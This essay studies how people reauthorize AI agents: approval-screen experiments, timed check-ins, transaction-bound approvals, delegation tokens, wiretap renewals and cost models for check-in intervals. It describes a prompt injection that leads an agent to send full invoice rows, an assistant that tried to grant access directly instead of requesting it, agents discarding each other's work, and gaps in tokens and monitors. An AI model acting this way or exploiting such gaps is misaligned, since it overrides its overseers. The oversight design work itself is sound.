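Sometimes even an alert reviewer can't tell what a request will do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 incident reports. User review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

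The information needed to judge a request may also lie several steps back. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

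Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people judge when they can see that history. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screen designs, and each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
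| The exact action, with its file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it better brought a further gain, but that gain may be due to chance because its uncertainty range includes zero. People who saw more information also took about twice as long over each decision, found the work more demanding and approved slightly fewer safe requests.

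Volunteers who saw the shortest description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though they made only twelve decisions in about 20 minutes and had little time to get tired. So poor information can cause bad approvals by itself. People may approve an even larger share of unsafe requests in ordinary use than in any of the four groups, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers far more reason to be suspicious than they would have in a normal day's work.

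*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which people worked with an agent whose code contained a hidden defect. In 65 of them, the person did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But in 23 cases the checking stayed generic, such as running the supplied example again, and people who saw evidence of the defect did not always deal with it. Oversight improved in the study's second round, so people do not always get worse with repetition.

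Developers also seem to pay less attention to actions than to code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%).

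Developers who inspect the exact changes an agent makes to their files, however, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, such as destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that the list of changes gives people something concrete to check. That would support the information explanation, but these are volunteers' reports of their own behaviour, and people who inspect changes may simply be more careful.

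#### An experiment that would tell them apart

The three explanations make different predictions about a dangerous request that researchers plant among ordinary ones.

| Explanation | Planted early in a session | Planted late | With fuller information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most requests are safe and reviewers are careful | Most people refuse it | Most people refuse it | Little change |
| Reviewers tire | Most people refuse it | Many approve it | Little change early in a session |
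| Reviewers lack information | Many approve it | Many approve it | More people refuse it |

Anthropic's result doesn't fit any row neatly. Its testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so they weren't careful reviewers who happened to see mostly safe requests. Tiredness within the session can't explain those early approvals. It could explain at most the later drop in the rejection rate from 17% to 5%. Lack of information is a less obvious explanation than in the invoice case, because the command itself was clearly dangerous. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their other work, or seen no reason to protect a test environment.

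A better experiment would vary the position of the planted request and the amount of information separately, and assign people to each combination at random. Participants would have something to lose, such as part of their payment, if they approved a harmful action. Some participants would also get a break halfway through. If tiredness caused the late approvals, people should do better after the break, but a break wouldn't help people who couldn't understand the request.

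### Requests that come by the clock

Research on agents covers timed check-ins much less than permission prompts. A timed check-in appears after a set period, such as an hour, even if nothing unusual has happened, while a permission prompt appears when an agent tries to take a specific action.

The closest experiment varied the number of steps between checks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart. In some trials, participants checked the work only at the end. In others, they also checked it at points chosen using a model of how long errors take to find and repair. With the extra checks, tasks took 13.5% less time on average, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

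Shorter checks might help people stay attentive, but the experiment measured time and preference rather than missed dangers, and its seven short trials were too few to reveal much about fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply and assumes that every request uses some of it, so an agent that refers 500 actions a day to a person could be less safe than one that refers five. But its results come from modelling, not from observing people. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the hours between check-ins on a real agent and counted the dangers that people missed.

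Some developers want check-ins based on time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Such a check-in comes when a task is running longer than planned, which gives the reviewer a reason to look. Developers more often wanted a pause before changes to critical code (65%) or when instructions were unclear (57%).

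#### Drivers and attention reminders

Carmakers have more experience with repeated requests. Some cars can steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road, and the car issues a reminder if she doesn't seem to be watching. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, published a study of how drivers respond to these reminders in a Tesla.

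In a study of partially automated driving, the car used a steering wheel sensor to check attention by detecting the driver's hands, according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*. Fourteen people drove more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating.

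IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many of the drivers quickly learned the timing of the reminders. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel. The system checked for hands on the wheel, and drivers put them there without necessarily watching the road.

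A check-in with a single "continue" button has the same weakness. It arrives on schedule, the person can answer it in a second, and a record of quick responses looks like careful supervision. If the database agent asks the engineer every hour whether to go on, she may learn to press the button without opening the log.

The driving study is good evidence about requests that people can satisfy by reflex, but weaker evidence about check-ins that require them to examine something. The driver responds to the car's reminder only to show that she is there and has nothing to approve or refuse, whereas a check-in can include a report on the work and a real choice. She also has to respond within seconds while the car keeps moving, but an agent can usually wait until the engineer has time to read.

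#### Passwords that expire

For many years, organisations forced people to change their passwords every few months, partly so that anyone who had stolen a password would lose access. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large study of whether this worked. It used data from more than 7,700 accounts to examine how hard it was for an attacker who knew an old password to guess the new one.

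Forced password changes often give limited protection because people replace old passwords in predictable ways. Someone might change "Summer1" to "Summer2", which a thief who has the old password could easily guess. NIST now tells services in its digital identity guidelines not to require regular password changes, and to force a change only when there is evidence that the password has been compromised.

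A renewal form could produce the same kind of response. If the engineer has to type a reason each time she extends the agent's access, she may paste in yesterday's reason with a new date. The company would then have a new approval on file even though she hadn't reconsidered whether the agent should keep its access.

Changing a password differs from reauthorizing an agent because the person has to invent and remember something, not assess whether work should continue. The new password fails because an attacker can guess it, not because someone reviewed the work carelessly. Failures of forced password changes are also weak evidence against expiring tokens. A computer generates each new token, so nobody has to remember it, and knowing the last one doesn't help a thief guess the next. A short token lifetime can therefore be useful even where forced password changes are not.

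NIST advises acting on evidence rather than on a fixed schedule. For agents, that would mean asking the engineer when something has changed, such as when a backup fails, rather than every hour. A scheduled check-in would still help catch changes that nobody reports to her, such as the postponed move, if she looks for them when she answers.

The number of requests a person receives also depends on how many agents she supervises. One agent that checks in every four hours would ask the engineer two or three times a night, too few to tire her much. If she supervised ten agents that each asked every hour, she would receive 80 requests in an eight-hour shift and pass the 50-prompt mark in Anthropic's test during the sixth hour. If the agents asked every four hours instead, she would receive 20 requests, but each answer would cover four times as much work.

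## What makes a renewal a fresh decision, and who may give it?

At midnight the database agent pauses and asks the engineer for another four hours. She wakes up, presses "continue" and goes back to sleep. This counts as reauthorization because a person made a new decision, but a script that pressed the button every night would have given the same answer. Waking her is worthwhile only if her answer can depend on how the job is going and whether the company still wants it done.

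### What a real renewal requires

For that to be possible, a renewal has to meet three conditions:

1. The person sees what the agent has done, what has changed since the last approval and what the agent will do next.
2. She can refuse, or grant less than the agent asked for.
3. If she doesn't answer, the authority ends.

Suppose the midnight request describes only the next step, copying tables 121 to 200. The engineer doesn't learn that nine of the first 120 copies are missing rows, so she lets a faulty process continue. If the request instead reports the finished copies but not the next step, she may assume the agent will spend the four hours copying, when it is about to delete the old tables.

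Changes are harder to report because the agent may not know about them. The agent's log doesn't show that the company postponed the move at 23:30, so a report based only on that log could be accurate and still lead the engineer to extend a job the company has put off. The request therefore needs information from other sources, such as the backup monitor and the project calendar.

If the engineer can't refuse, she can only acknowledge the message, like the drivers who nudged the steering wheel. A "refuse" button doesn't help much if pressing it would leave customer records split between two servers, so the agent should reach a safe stopping point before it asks. The engineer also needs a way to narrow the grant. If she is happy with the copying but worried about the deletions, she could then allow copying until 02:00 and forbid deletion. With only a yes-or-no choice, she would have to stop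 useful work or permit something she doubts.

Now suppose the agent continues unless she objects within ten minutes. If she sleeps through the message, the agent carries on as if she had read the report and agreed. This is the same silent renewal that the refresh token allows, with a notification added. If the authority instead expires when nobody replies, the agent can't get more time unless someone answers, but the work stops whenever nobody is available.

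Together, the three conditions make a considered decision possible, but they can't guarantee one, because the engineer can still press "continue" without reading anything.

### An order that changes after approval

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, describes an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. The screen shows the supplier, the quantity and a maximum price, and the system verifies her identity. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the shipping destination. If the system treats her approval as permission to "complete the purchase", the agent can order more machines than she agreed to and send them somewhere else.

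A time limit alone doesn't prevent this. Tsipursky's example of a suitably short approval is five minutes, but this order changed after two. A one-minute limit would have caught that change, but not one made after thirty seconds. His remedy is to tie the approval to the transaction on the screen. A material change to the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions would then cancel the approval, and the agent would have to ask again. The time limit is still useful because it stops the agent from placing the original order three weeks later, when the factory may no longer need the machines.

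One way to tie an approval to a transaction comes from Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from ChainIT, a company that is promoting its own authorization system. For the machinery order, it would work roughly like this:

1. The system writes the order in a fixed format.
2. It computes a digest of the order, a short string that changes if any detail in the order changes.
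3. The employee approves the order with that digest.
4. The system issues a credential that works once, for a short time, and only for an order with the same digest.
5. The payment service checks the credential as it makes the payment and refuses if the digest is different.

This protects only the details that go into the digest. The fields Blackburn and colleagues list mainly describe the payment, such as the payer, payee, amount and fees. A company buying machinery would also have to include the quantity and the shipping address, or the agent could change them without affecting the digest.

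Requiring an exact match also blocks harmless changes. If the delivery charge falls by three dollars, the digest changes and the employee gets another request. Because she approved a maximum price, the system could check the price against that limit and require an exact match only for the other details. The company has to decide in advance which changes need a new decision.

The screen must also show the order that the system will carry out. Blackburn and colleagues mention cases where two people approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends to the bank. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a safeguard against a similar problem when an agent requests access to a dashboard on an employee's behalf. The service that grants access reads the approved details from a workflow record and ignores whatever the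 agent says was approved.

The engineer can't approve thousands of database actions one by one. She can approve a plan that lists the tables, the permitted operations and an end time, and the servers can refuse anything outside it. But this doesn't help when the move is postponed, because copying table 121 is still within the plan even though the reason for it has gone. A renewal therefore has to include a check that the purpose still holds, as well as a check that the action matches what she approved.

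### What a face scan proves

Some companies want people to confirm important approvals with a face scan or a physical security key. IBM describes a system, built with the security companies Yubico and Auth0, that lets routine actions proceed and sends high-risk ones to a person. The person might see the request "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and approve it by tapping a key. IBM claims this provides "non-repudiation", or clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action.

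Requiring a person to tap a physical key makes it much harder for software to fake the approval step. Without that protection, an agent that can press its own "approve" button doesn't need a person. Agents may try to get around an approval even when nobody has attacked them. In the test that prompted Biometric Update's article, a tester told an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant was supposed to file an access request, but it tried to grant the access directly.

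But the tap shows only that someone with the key was present, and that person may not know whether the company owes Vendor X any money or why the bank details changed last week. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were all present, and many still approved unsafe requests. Tsipursky therefore wants the screen to show the exact change, the records or money at stake and the consequences of proceeding. He also wants the person to be able to ask a question or send the decision to someone with different authority.

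A company could test whether people read a request by asking for something that isn't on the button, such as the number of tables the agent still has to copy. But the engineer could copy the number from the screen without considering whether the move should go ahead. Tsipursky suggests a more informative simulation, in which the agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes an important term. The company can measure how many employees notice and whether the system cancels the original approval.

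Being present also doesn't give a person the authority to approve. In Biometric Update's example, the system checks just before granting access that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. It also checks that the employee who requested access is still eligible, and pauses the request if she has moved to other work.

### How a delegation record works

When something goes wrong, the company needs to know who approved the work and what they agreed to. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, a standard way to record this in a signed token that travels with the task. The token records who authorized the work, what that person intended, in ordinary language, and limits such as how sensitive the data is and whether the agent may use the network. Each agent that receives the task adds a signed entry summarizing what it intends to do.

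By default, a token expires after 24 hours. To reauthorize the work, the company issues a new token that contains the old one's identifier. The signature covers this link, so nobody can change it later without detection. Here is how the database job might look if the engineer narrowed her approval at midnight:

| Field | Token from 18:00 | Token from midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 18:00 the next day | 02:00 |
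| Stated intent | Move the customer database to the new server tonight | Copy tables 121 to 200 and delete nothing |
| Permitted tools | Read, write, delete | Read, write |
| Previous token | None | Identifier of the 18:00 token |

An auditor could see from these two tokens that she withdrew permission to delete and shortened the job. The 24-hour default is too long for this task, because the first token expires ten hours after she returns to work. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes rather than hours where security needs are higher.

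The protocol records the engineer's limits but doesn't enforce them. If the agent tries to delete a table at 01:00, another program has to check that against her stated intent and block it. An agent can also add a misleading summary of its next action, and the signature will still be valid. In the first version of the protocol, the issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry proves that the issuer recorded a step but not which agent took it.

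The new token also doesn't cancel the old one. A service can check a token without contacting anyone, using only the issuer's public key, the current session's identifier and a clock. None of the seven required checks tests for a newer token. If the agent presents the 18:00 token at 03:00 in the same session, it passes, even though the engineer has since forbidden deletion and her new token expired at 02:00. To enforce the narrower grant, the company would have to start a new session or change the agent's access in another system.

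A valid record also does not prove that the engineer made a decision. The issuer's software enters her name, and the protocol makes separate proof that a human took part optional. A program with access to the issuer's key could create a new token in her name every day, each correctly linked to the last. The token has no field for what was on her screen, which Tsipursky thinks an approval record should include.

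Paper records can have the same fault. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Giordano* concerns a wiretap whose original application and later extension both named a senior Justice Department official as the approver. Hearings on the evidence revealed that he had approved neither. The Supreme Court ruled the evidence inadmissible in 1974 because Congress had meant a small group of senior officials to decide personally whether to apply for wiretaps.

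### How US wiretaps get extended

Wiretap orders are a useful comparison because they also grant temporary authority to do something intrusive, and the law details what a renewal requires. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, an order may last only as long as necessary, up to 30 days, and must end as soon as investigators achieve its objective.

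To get an extension, investigators must submit a new application under oath. It must meet all the requirements of the original and either report the results so far or give a reasonable explanation of why there are none. The judge must make the same findings again, including that there is probable cause and that ordinary investigative methods have failed or seem unlikely to work. The judge can ask for more evidence, grant a modified order or require progress reports. Like the original order, an extension can last no more than 30 days.

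This procedure meets all three conditions for a real renewal. The judge learns what the wiretap has produced and why investigators want to continue, the judge can refuse or narrow the request, and the authority ends if the judge does nothing. In an emergency, certain officers can start a wiretap without an order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses.

A 1977 case published by Justia shows how a renewal can change the scope of authority. Prosecutors in New Jersey had a wiretap on four telephones. When they applied on 31 August for another 20 days, they left out one line because it was out of service. They also reported new evidence that the suspects were using a different number, and the judge authorized a wiretap on it. In September they asked for only ten more days, on three phones. At midnight, the database agent could similarly leave the tables it has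 finished out of its request, explain why some copies failed and ask for only as much time as the rest should take.

The comparison has limits. A judge hears only the investigators' side and relies on their report, as the engineer relies on the agent's. But the investigators swear to their account, and the judge doesn't work for them. The engineer wants her own project finished, so she may be too willing to extend the agent's authority. A full application with new evidence also suits a monthly decision much better than an hourly one.

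#### What a high approval rate means

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* records 1,735 authorized wiretaps and 1,242 extensions. The average extension lasted 30 days, the legal maximum. Judges extended one order in California ten times, for a total of 330 days. The report's summary omits the number of requests judges refused, so it doesn't give an approval rate for 2025.

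Older figures do include refusals. According to U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*, investigators made 30,694 applications between 2005 and 2015, and judges authorized all but eight (99.97%). The table lists extensions separately but does not show how many extension requests failed.

Such a high rate might mean that judges approve almost anything, or that prosecutors prepare their applications carefully and don't submit weak ones. A wiretap cost an average of $92,963 in 2025, which is another reason not to request one without a good case. The approval rate is consistent with both explanations, as it was for Claude Code's users.

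An approval rate for final applications can leave out earlier changes and refusals, as figures from another court show. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, and the government must send it a draft at least a week before seeking a decision. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified only eight. But the courts' own count starts with the drafts and also includes requests for physical searches. Of 257 proposed applications, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so it changed or refused 39% of the proposals.

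This doesn't show that judges change ordinary wiretap applications as often, because those go through a different procedure. The figures also don't show whether the changes were important. But they suggest that a company should record more than the number of final approvals. The *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, lists separate totals, as the law requires, for orders granted, modified and denied. For agents, a company could also count the requests that someone withdrew after a reviewer raised a question.

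A renewal requirement can also limit authority without any refusals, because people may decide not to ask. There were 493 fewer extensions than wiretaps in 2025, and some orders had several extensions, so at least 493 of the reported wiretaps apparently had none. The figure is rough because prosecutors hadn't supplied data for 329 of the wiretaps. Zuckerman Spaeder, a law firm, notes that prosecutors and judges have criticized the annual report as outdated and incomplete. Still, many investigators seem to have let their authority end, and an approval rate doesn't count those decisions. An agent that files its own renewal requests removes this restraint, because asking takes it almost no effort.

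### Who may renew

The engineer could leave renewals to the agent that started a task, to an automated classifier that checks actions, or to a person.

#### A parent agent

When the database agent gives a helper one hour to compare two tables, the agent is well placed to decide whether the helper needs another 20 minutes. It has the details of the task, is running at 03:00 and can answer in seconds. Asking the engineer would give her another request to handle and little information she needs.

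The objection is that a parent agent has no authority of its own to extend. Blackburn and colleagues write that "an agent is a subject of authority, not a source of it." A parent agent can share out the time a person has granted, but if it could add to that time, a chain of agents could keep itself running forever. The parent may also be a poor judge of its own plan. If the database agent has misunderstood which customers to move, it will conclude that a helper moving the wrong customers is doing its job.

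The risk grows as the chain gets longer. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. Current AI systems comply with most requests that don't break a clear rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through several agents without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice ambiguous requests and then challenge them or ask for human verification. That would help, but an agent that doesn't recognize its misunderstanding won't know to ask. It is therefore safer to let parent agents renew subtasks only within a purpose and an end date that a person has set.

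#### A classifier

The argument for a classifier is that it detects dangerous actions more reliably than people do. In Anthropic's experiment, it stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did, and it did no worse late in a session. It can also check every action, which would exhaust a person.

Supporters of human renewal can reply that this experiment tested commands that were dangerous in themselves. After the company postpones the move, the database agent issues the same ordinary copy commands as before. Even an accurate classifier would not stop them if it checked only the commands.

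If the company gave the classifier access to the project calendar and the backup monitor, the classifier would catch the postponement if someone had entered it, and might do so faster than an engineer whom someone has to wake. But people often make such decisions in a phone call or a meeting before anyone updates a calendar. A classifier can also make the same mistake in every session. If it wrongly treats one kind of deletion as harmless, it may let every agent in the company carry one out on the same night.

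#### A person

A person may know that the purpose has changed when no system has recorded it. That is a reason to send the renewal request to someone likely to know. The engineer at home knows less about the failing backups than her colleague on night duty, and a rule that "a human must approve" could send the request to someone who knows nothing about the change.

People can also accept a risk on the company's behalf. Suppose the old server will shut down on Monday, so postponing the move could leave customers without service. Continuing without backups might be the better choice, even though it could destroy records. A classifier could estimate the chance of losing data, but someone responsible for those records has to decide whether the company should take that risk. The colleague on night duty may not have that authority, even if they know the most about the backups.

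Managers could make the decision in advance by writing a policy that allows the move to continue without backups if the old server has less than two days left. Software could apply the policy at midnight, and a person would still have accepted the risk. This works for situations that the managers foresaw. In other situations, it has the same weakness as a commander's approval of a long weapons operation, because nobody has judged what is actually happening.

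Human renewal also depends on how much one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. If the number is small and a company sends every renewal to a person, few of the answers will be real decisions.

#### Software for actions, people for purposes

These arguments support letting software check each action and renew short-lived credentials, but only within a purpose and an end date that a person has approved. A person would decide whether to extend the purpose. Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for payments, in which an agent can act alone within set limits but needs a person's approval for a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or an irreversible payment method.

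For the database job, the division could look like this:

| Event | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The hourly token expires and the job is within its plan | Software | The purpose and end date haven't changed |
| A helper needs 20 more minutes to compare tables | The database agent | The extra time fits within the job's own limit |
| The agent tries to delete a table outside the plan | Software blocks it | Nobody approved the deletion |
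| The job needs to run past 02:00 | The engineer | The agent is asking for new authority |
| The backups fail | Someone responsible for the customer records | The company has to accept the risk or stop |

It isn't always clear which decisions software may make. Deleting the old tables is part of the plan, but it also leaves the company unable to switch back if the new server fails, so a person should probably approve it separately. A series of individually harmless actions can also add up to something nobody wanted, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. The software therefore has to track the combined effect of the agent's actions and refer the job to a person when that effect goes beyond the approved purpose.

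The division would reduce the number of requests, but Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that people would answer the remaining ones more carefully. Questions about purpose might hold their attention better, and Claude Code users' readiness to reject plans is weak evidence for this. A company could test this by occasionally sending a renewal request for a job it has already cancelled and counting how many people approve it.

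## How often should a person be asked, given the work lost by waiting?

Even if software handles routine renewals and a person decides only whether the job should continue, the company has to choose how often to ask her. Asking too rarely can let a mistake run on for hours, while asking too often takes up her time and leaves the agent idle until she answers.

### What should trigger a check-in?

A check-in can come after a set time, after a set number of steps, before an irreversible action, or when something relevant to the job changes. Each trigger misses some cases.

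| Trigger | What it suits | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Slow changes that nobody reports | Two minutes into a run, agents start discarding one another's work |
| Number of steps | An agent that is stuck in a loop or works very fast | One copy command runs for five hours, and the company postpones the move in the meantime |
| Irreversible action | Payments, deletions, outgoing email | Thousands of permitted reads add up to a copy of the whole customer database |
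| Change of circumstances | A failed backup, a postponed project | The agent misunderstood the task at the start, and nothing outside has changed since |

The two-minute case happened in May 2026, when Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, his program for running JavaScript, in the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents shared one copy of the code and interfered with each other's work. One agent ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes, another ran the command that restores them, and an agent then ran a command that discards unfinished changes. Sumner had the agents' instructions changed to forbid such commands. An hourly check-in would have come 58 minutes later. A rule that stopped the agents before any command that discards work would have been more useful.

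The problem of permitted reads is harder to fix because no single read is worth stopping. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of access control and found that they at best partly limited the combined effect of individually allowed calls. A use-count limit would cap the number of reads, but someone would have to know in advance how many the task needs.

Software that asks a person only when it detects an agent going wrong can miss failures. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing monitor that advises a coding agent when its actions match a known pattern of trouble. The agent failed 152 of 300 bug-fixing tasks, and the monitor gave no advice in 35 of those failures. In those 35, the agent's actions looked normal, but its reasoning led it to change the wrong part of the code, write faulty logic in the right part, or repair only some of the bug.

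According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This works well for an agent that keeps attempting things it shouldn't, but it would miss the postponed move, as would any check on commands alone.

The agent on the database job therefore needs to check with a person before it switches customers to the new server, when a backup fails, and at scheduled times to cover problems the first two checks miss.

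### The interval that costs least

Engineers who maintain railway tracks and drains also have to decide how often to inspect something. Inspections cost money, but so does a fault that nobody has found. Zhou and colleagues point to this research as a parallel for supervising agents. A simple version needs four quantities:

- Each check-in costs c, mainly in the person's time.
- Errors occur at random, at an average rate of λ per hour.
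- An error costs d for every hour that it lasts.
- Each check-in finds an existing error with probability q, whatever happened at earlier check-ins.

If the person checks every T hours, the loss from check-ins is c/T per hour. An error is equally likely to start at any moment between two check-ins, so it lasts T/2 hours on average before the next one. Each time she misses it, it lasts another T hours. She needs 1/q check-ins on average to find it, so she misses it an average of 1/q − 1 times. The error's average duration in hours is therefore T/2 + (1/q − 1)T, or T(1/q − 1/2).

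The total cost per hour is:

c/T + λdT(1/q − 1/2)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T* = √(c / (λd(1/q − 1/2)))

In an example with invented values, a check-in costs $10, or six minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. An error occurs every 20 hours on average and costs $40 an hour until someone finds it. If the engineer always notices an existing error (q = 1), she should check every 3.2 hours, and the total cost is $6.32 an hour. If she notices only 17% of existing errors at each check, the best interval falls to about 58 minutes and the total rises to $20.75 an hour. The 17% comes from Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, so applying it to timed check-ins is only a guess.

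The company doesn't need exact values, because the total changes slowly near the best interval. An interval twice or half as long as T* raises the total by 25%. The square root also makes the best interval less sensitive to the error rate. If a new model made a tenth as many errors, the best interval would grow only about threefold.

#### One night is shorter than the formula assumes

The formula treats the agent as running indefinitely, so an error that the engineer keeps missing goes on costing money. The database job ends after 14 hours, and suppose that a thorough review at 08:00 would find any remaining errors. With the same invented values and evenly spaced check-ins, the night would cost:

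| Check-ins before morning | Chance of finding an existing error | Cost of check-ins | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 | $196 | $196 |
| 13, one every hour | 17% | $130 | $97 | $227 |
| 2 | 17% | $20 | $168 | $188 |
| 3 | 100% | $30 | $49 | $79 |

Hourly check-ins at 17% would cost more than leaving the agent alone until morning, although the formula puts the best interval at about an hour. Two check-ins at 17% would save only $8 over the night, while three careful ones would save $117. Even if a careful check-in took four times as long and cost $40, three would bring the total to $169, which is still less than the lowest total at 17%. So for this job, the company would gain more by giving the engineer a report that makes errors easy to see than by waking her more often.

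#### When frequent requests make people less careful

The calculations so far assume that the engineer is equally likely to notice an error however often the company asks, but her detection rate might fall as requests become more frequent. Over an indefinite run with hourly check-ins, errors cost $10.76 an hour if she has a 17% chance of noticing one at each check-in (q = 0.17). Checking in every 15 minutes would reduce this to $2.69 an hour if she stayed as careful. If her detection rate fell to 5%, the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts, errors would cost $9.75 an hour. The company would then save about $1 an hour in errors but spend $40 an hour on check-ins instead of $10.

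These values are also illustrative, and no experiment has linked a 15-minute interval to a 5% detection rate. But whatever the dollar amounts, asking four times as often brings no benefit if it makes the person a quarter as likely to notice an error.

Assuming that each check-in is a fresh chance to catch errors also makes frequent requests look more useful than they are. If the engineer missed nine incomplete tables at 20:00 because the report didn't list them, she will miss them again at 21:00. Some errors may not appear on any screen the agent shows her, and asking more often won't uncover those.

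### Harm that happens at once

The formula doesn't work when an error does all its damage immediately. Suppose the agent emails the customer database to a stranger, causing damage D. No later check-in can reduce that damage. The total loss per hour becomes c/T + λD, and since only the first term depends on T, never asking would minimize the total.

A scheduled check-in is the wrong control for this kind of error, because someone or something has to examine the email before the agent sends it. That doesn't make human review a bad control in general. A company could require approval for irreversible actions and use the formula to schedule check-ins only for mistakes that get worse with time.

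Other errors are easy to fix at first but become harder to fix as later work builds on them. A wrong customer number in the first table may spread to fifty other tables by midnight. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an agent that made a mistake had to repeat every step from that point on. Checks during the task cut the total time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but by only 2% when it came in the middle. They added 4.5% when it came late, because there was little to redo.

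Evenly spaced check-ins are therefore probably not the best. The model Zhou and colleagues used to place the checks works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, it compares the time needed to check now with the time the user would expect to spend finding and repairing a mistake later. In their five-step example, the first two steps each have a 30% chance of failure and the rest 10% or 15%. After the first step, the model places checks after the second and third, then none until the end.

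The engineer could apply this by starting the job at 17:00 instead of 18:00 and inspecting the first few tables before going home. A mistake in the procedure would have affected little by then and would still be easy to fix.

### Should the interval change during a run?

Assuming a constant error rate is another simplification. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that some setup was missing, but the setup was in code it had already inspected. A supervisor who saw the first error had to decide whether to take over, check later claims more closely or let the agent continue. If one error makes others more likely, checking later claims more closely is better than keeping to a fixed schedule.

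Wang and colleagues found some evidence that different runs need different intervals. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 inspect the work of a coding agent built on a smaller model every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and give it advice. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without help, it succeeded 23.9% of the time with checks every 3 steps and 14.2% with checks every 15. On 145 tasks that it had solved without help, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and frequent checks mostly used more computing.

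The supervisor in this test was a stronger model that also supplied hints, so the gain may come from extra help as much as from catching errors sooner. No person could answer every three steps, but the same idea could work with intervals of hours. In Wang and colleagues' own design, the interval grows by a fixed amount after each inspection that finds nothing serious, up to a maximum. If the monitor rejects a step, the interval returns to its starting value. With this design, the agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did unsupervised.

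For the database job, the first check-in might come after 30 minutes and later ones after one, two and four hours, provided each check-in finds nothing serious. If the engineer's approval is enough to meet that condition, an engineer who presses "continue" without reading would lengthen the interval each time, and the least careful supervisors would give the agent the most freedom. The company could instead lengthen the interval only when a separate program has compared the copied tables with the originals and found no differences.

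### What waiting costs

An agent that works for an hour and then waits 30 minutes for an answer is idle for a third of the time. In general, the share of time lost is w/(T + w), where T is the working time between requests and w is the average wait. With the same 30-minute wait, asking after every four hours of work would reduce the loss to 11%.

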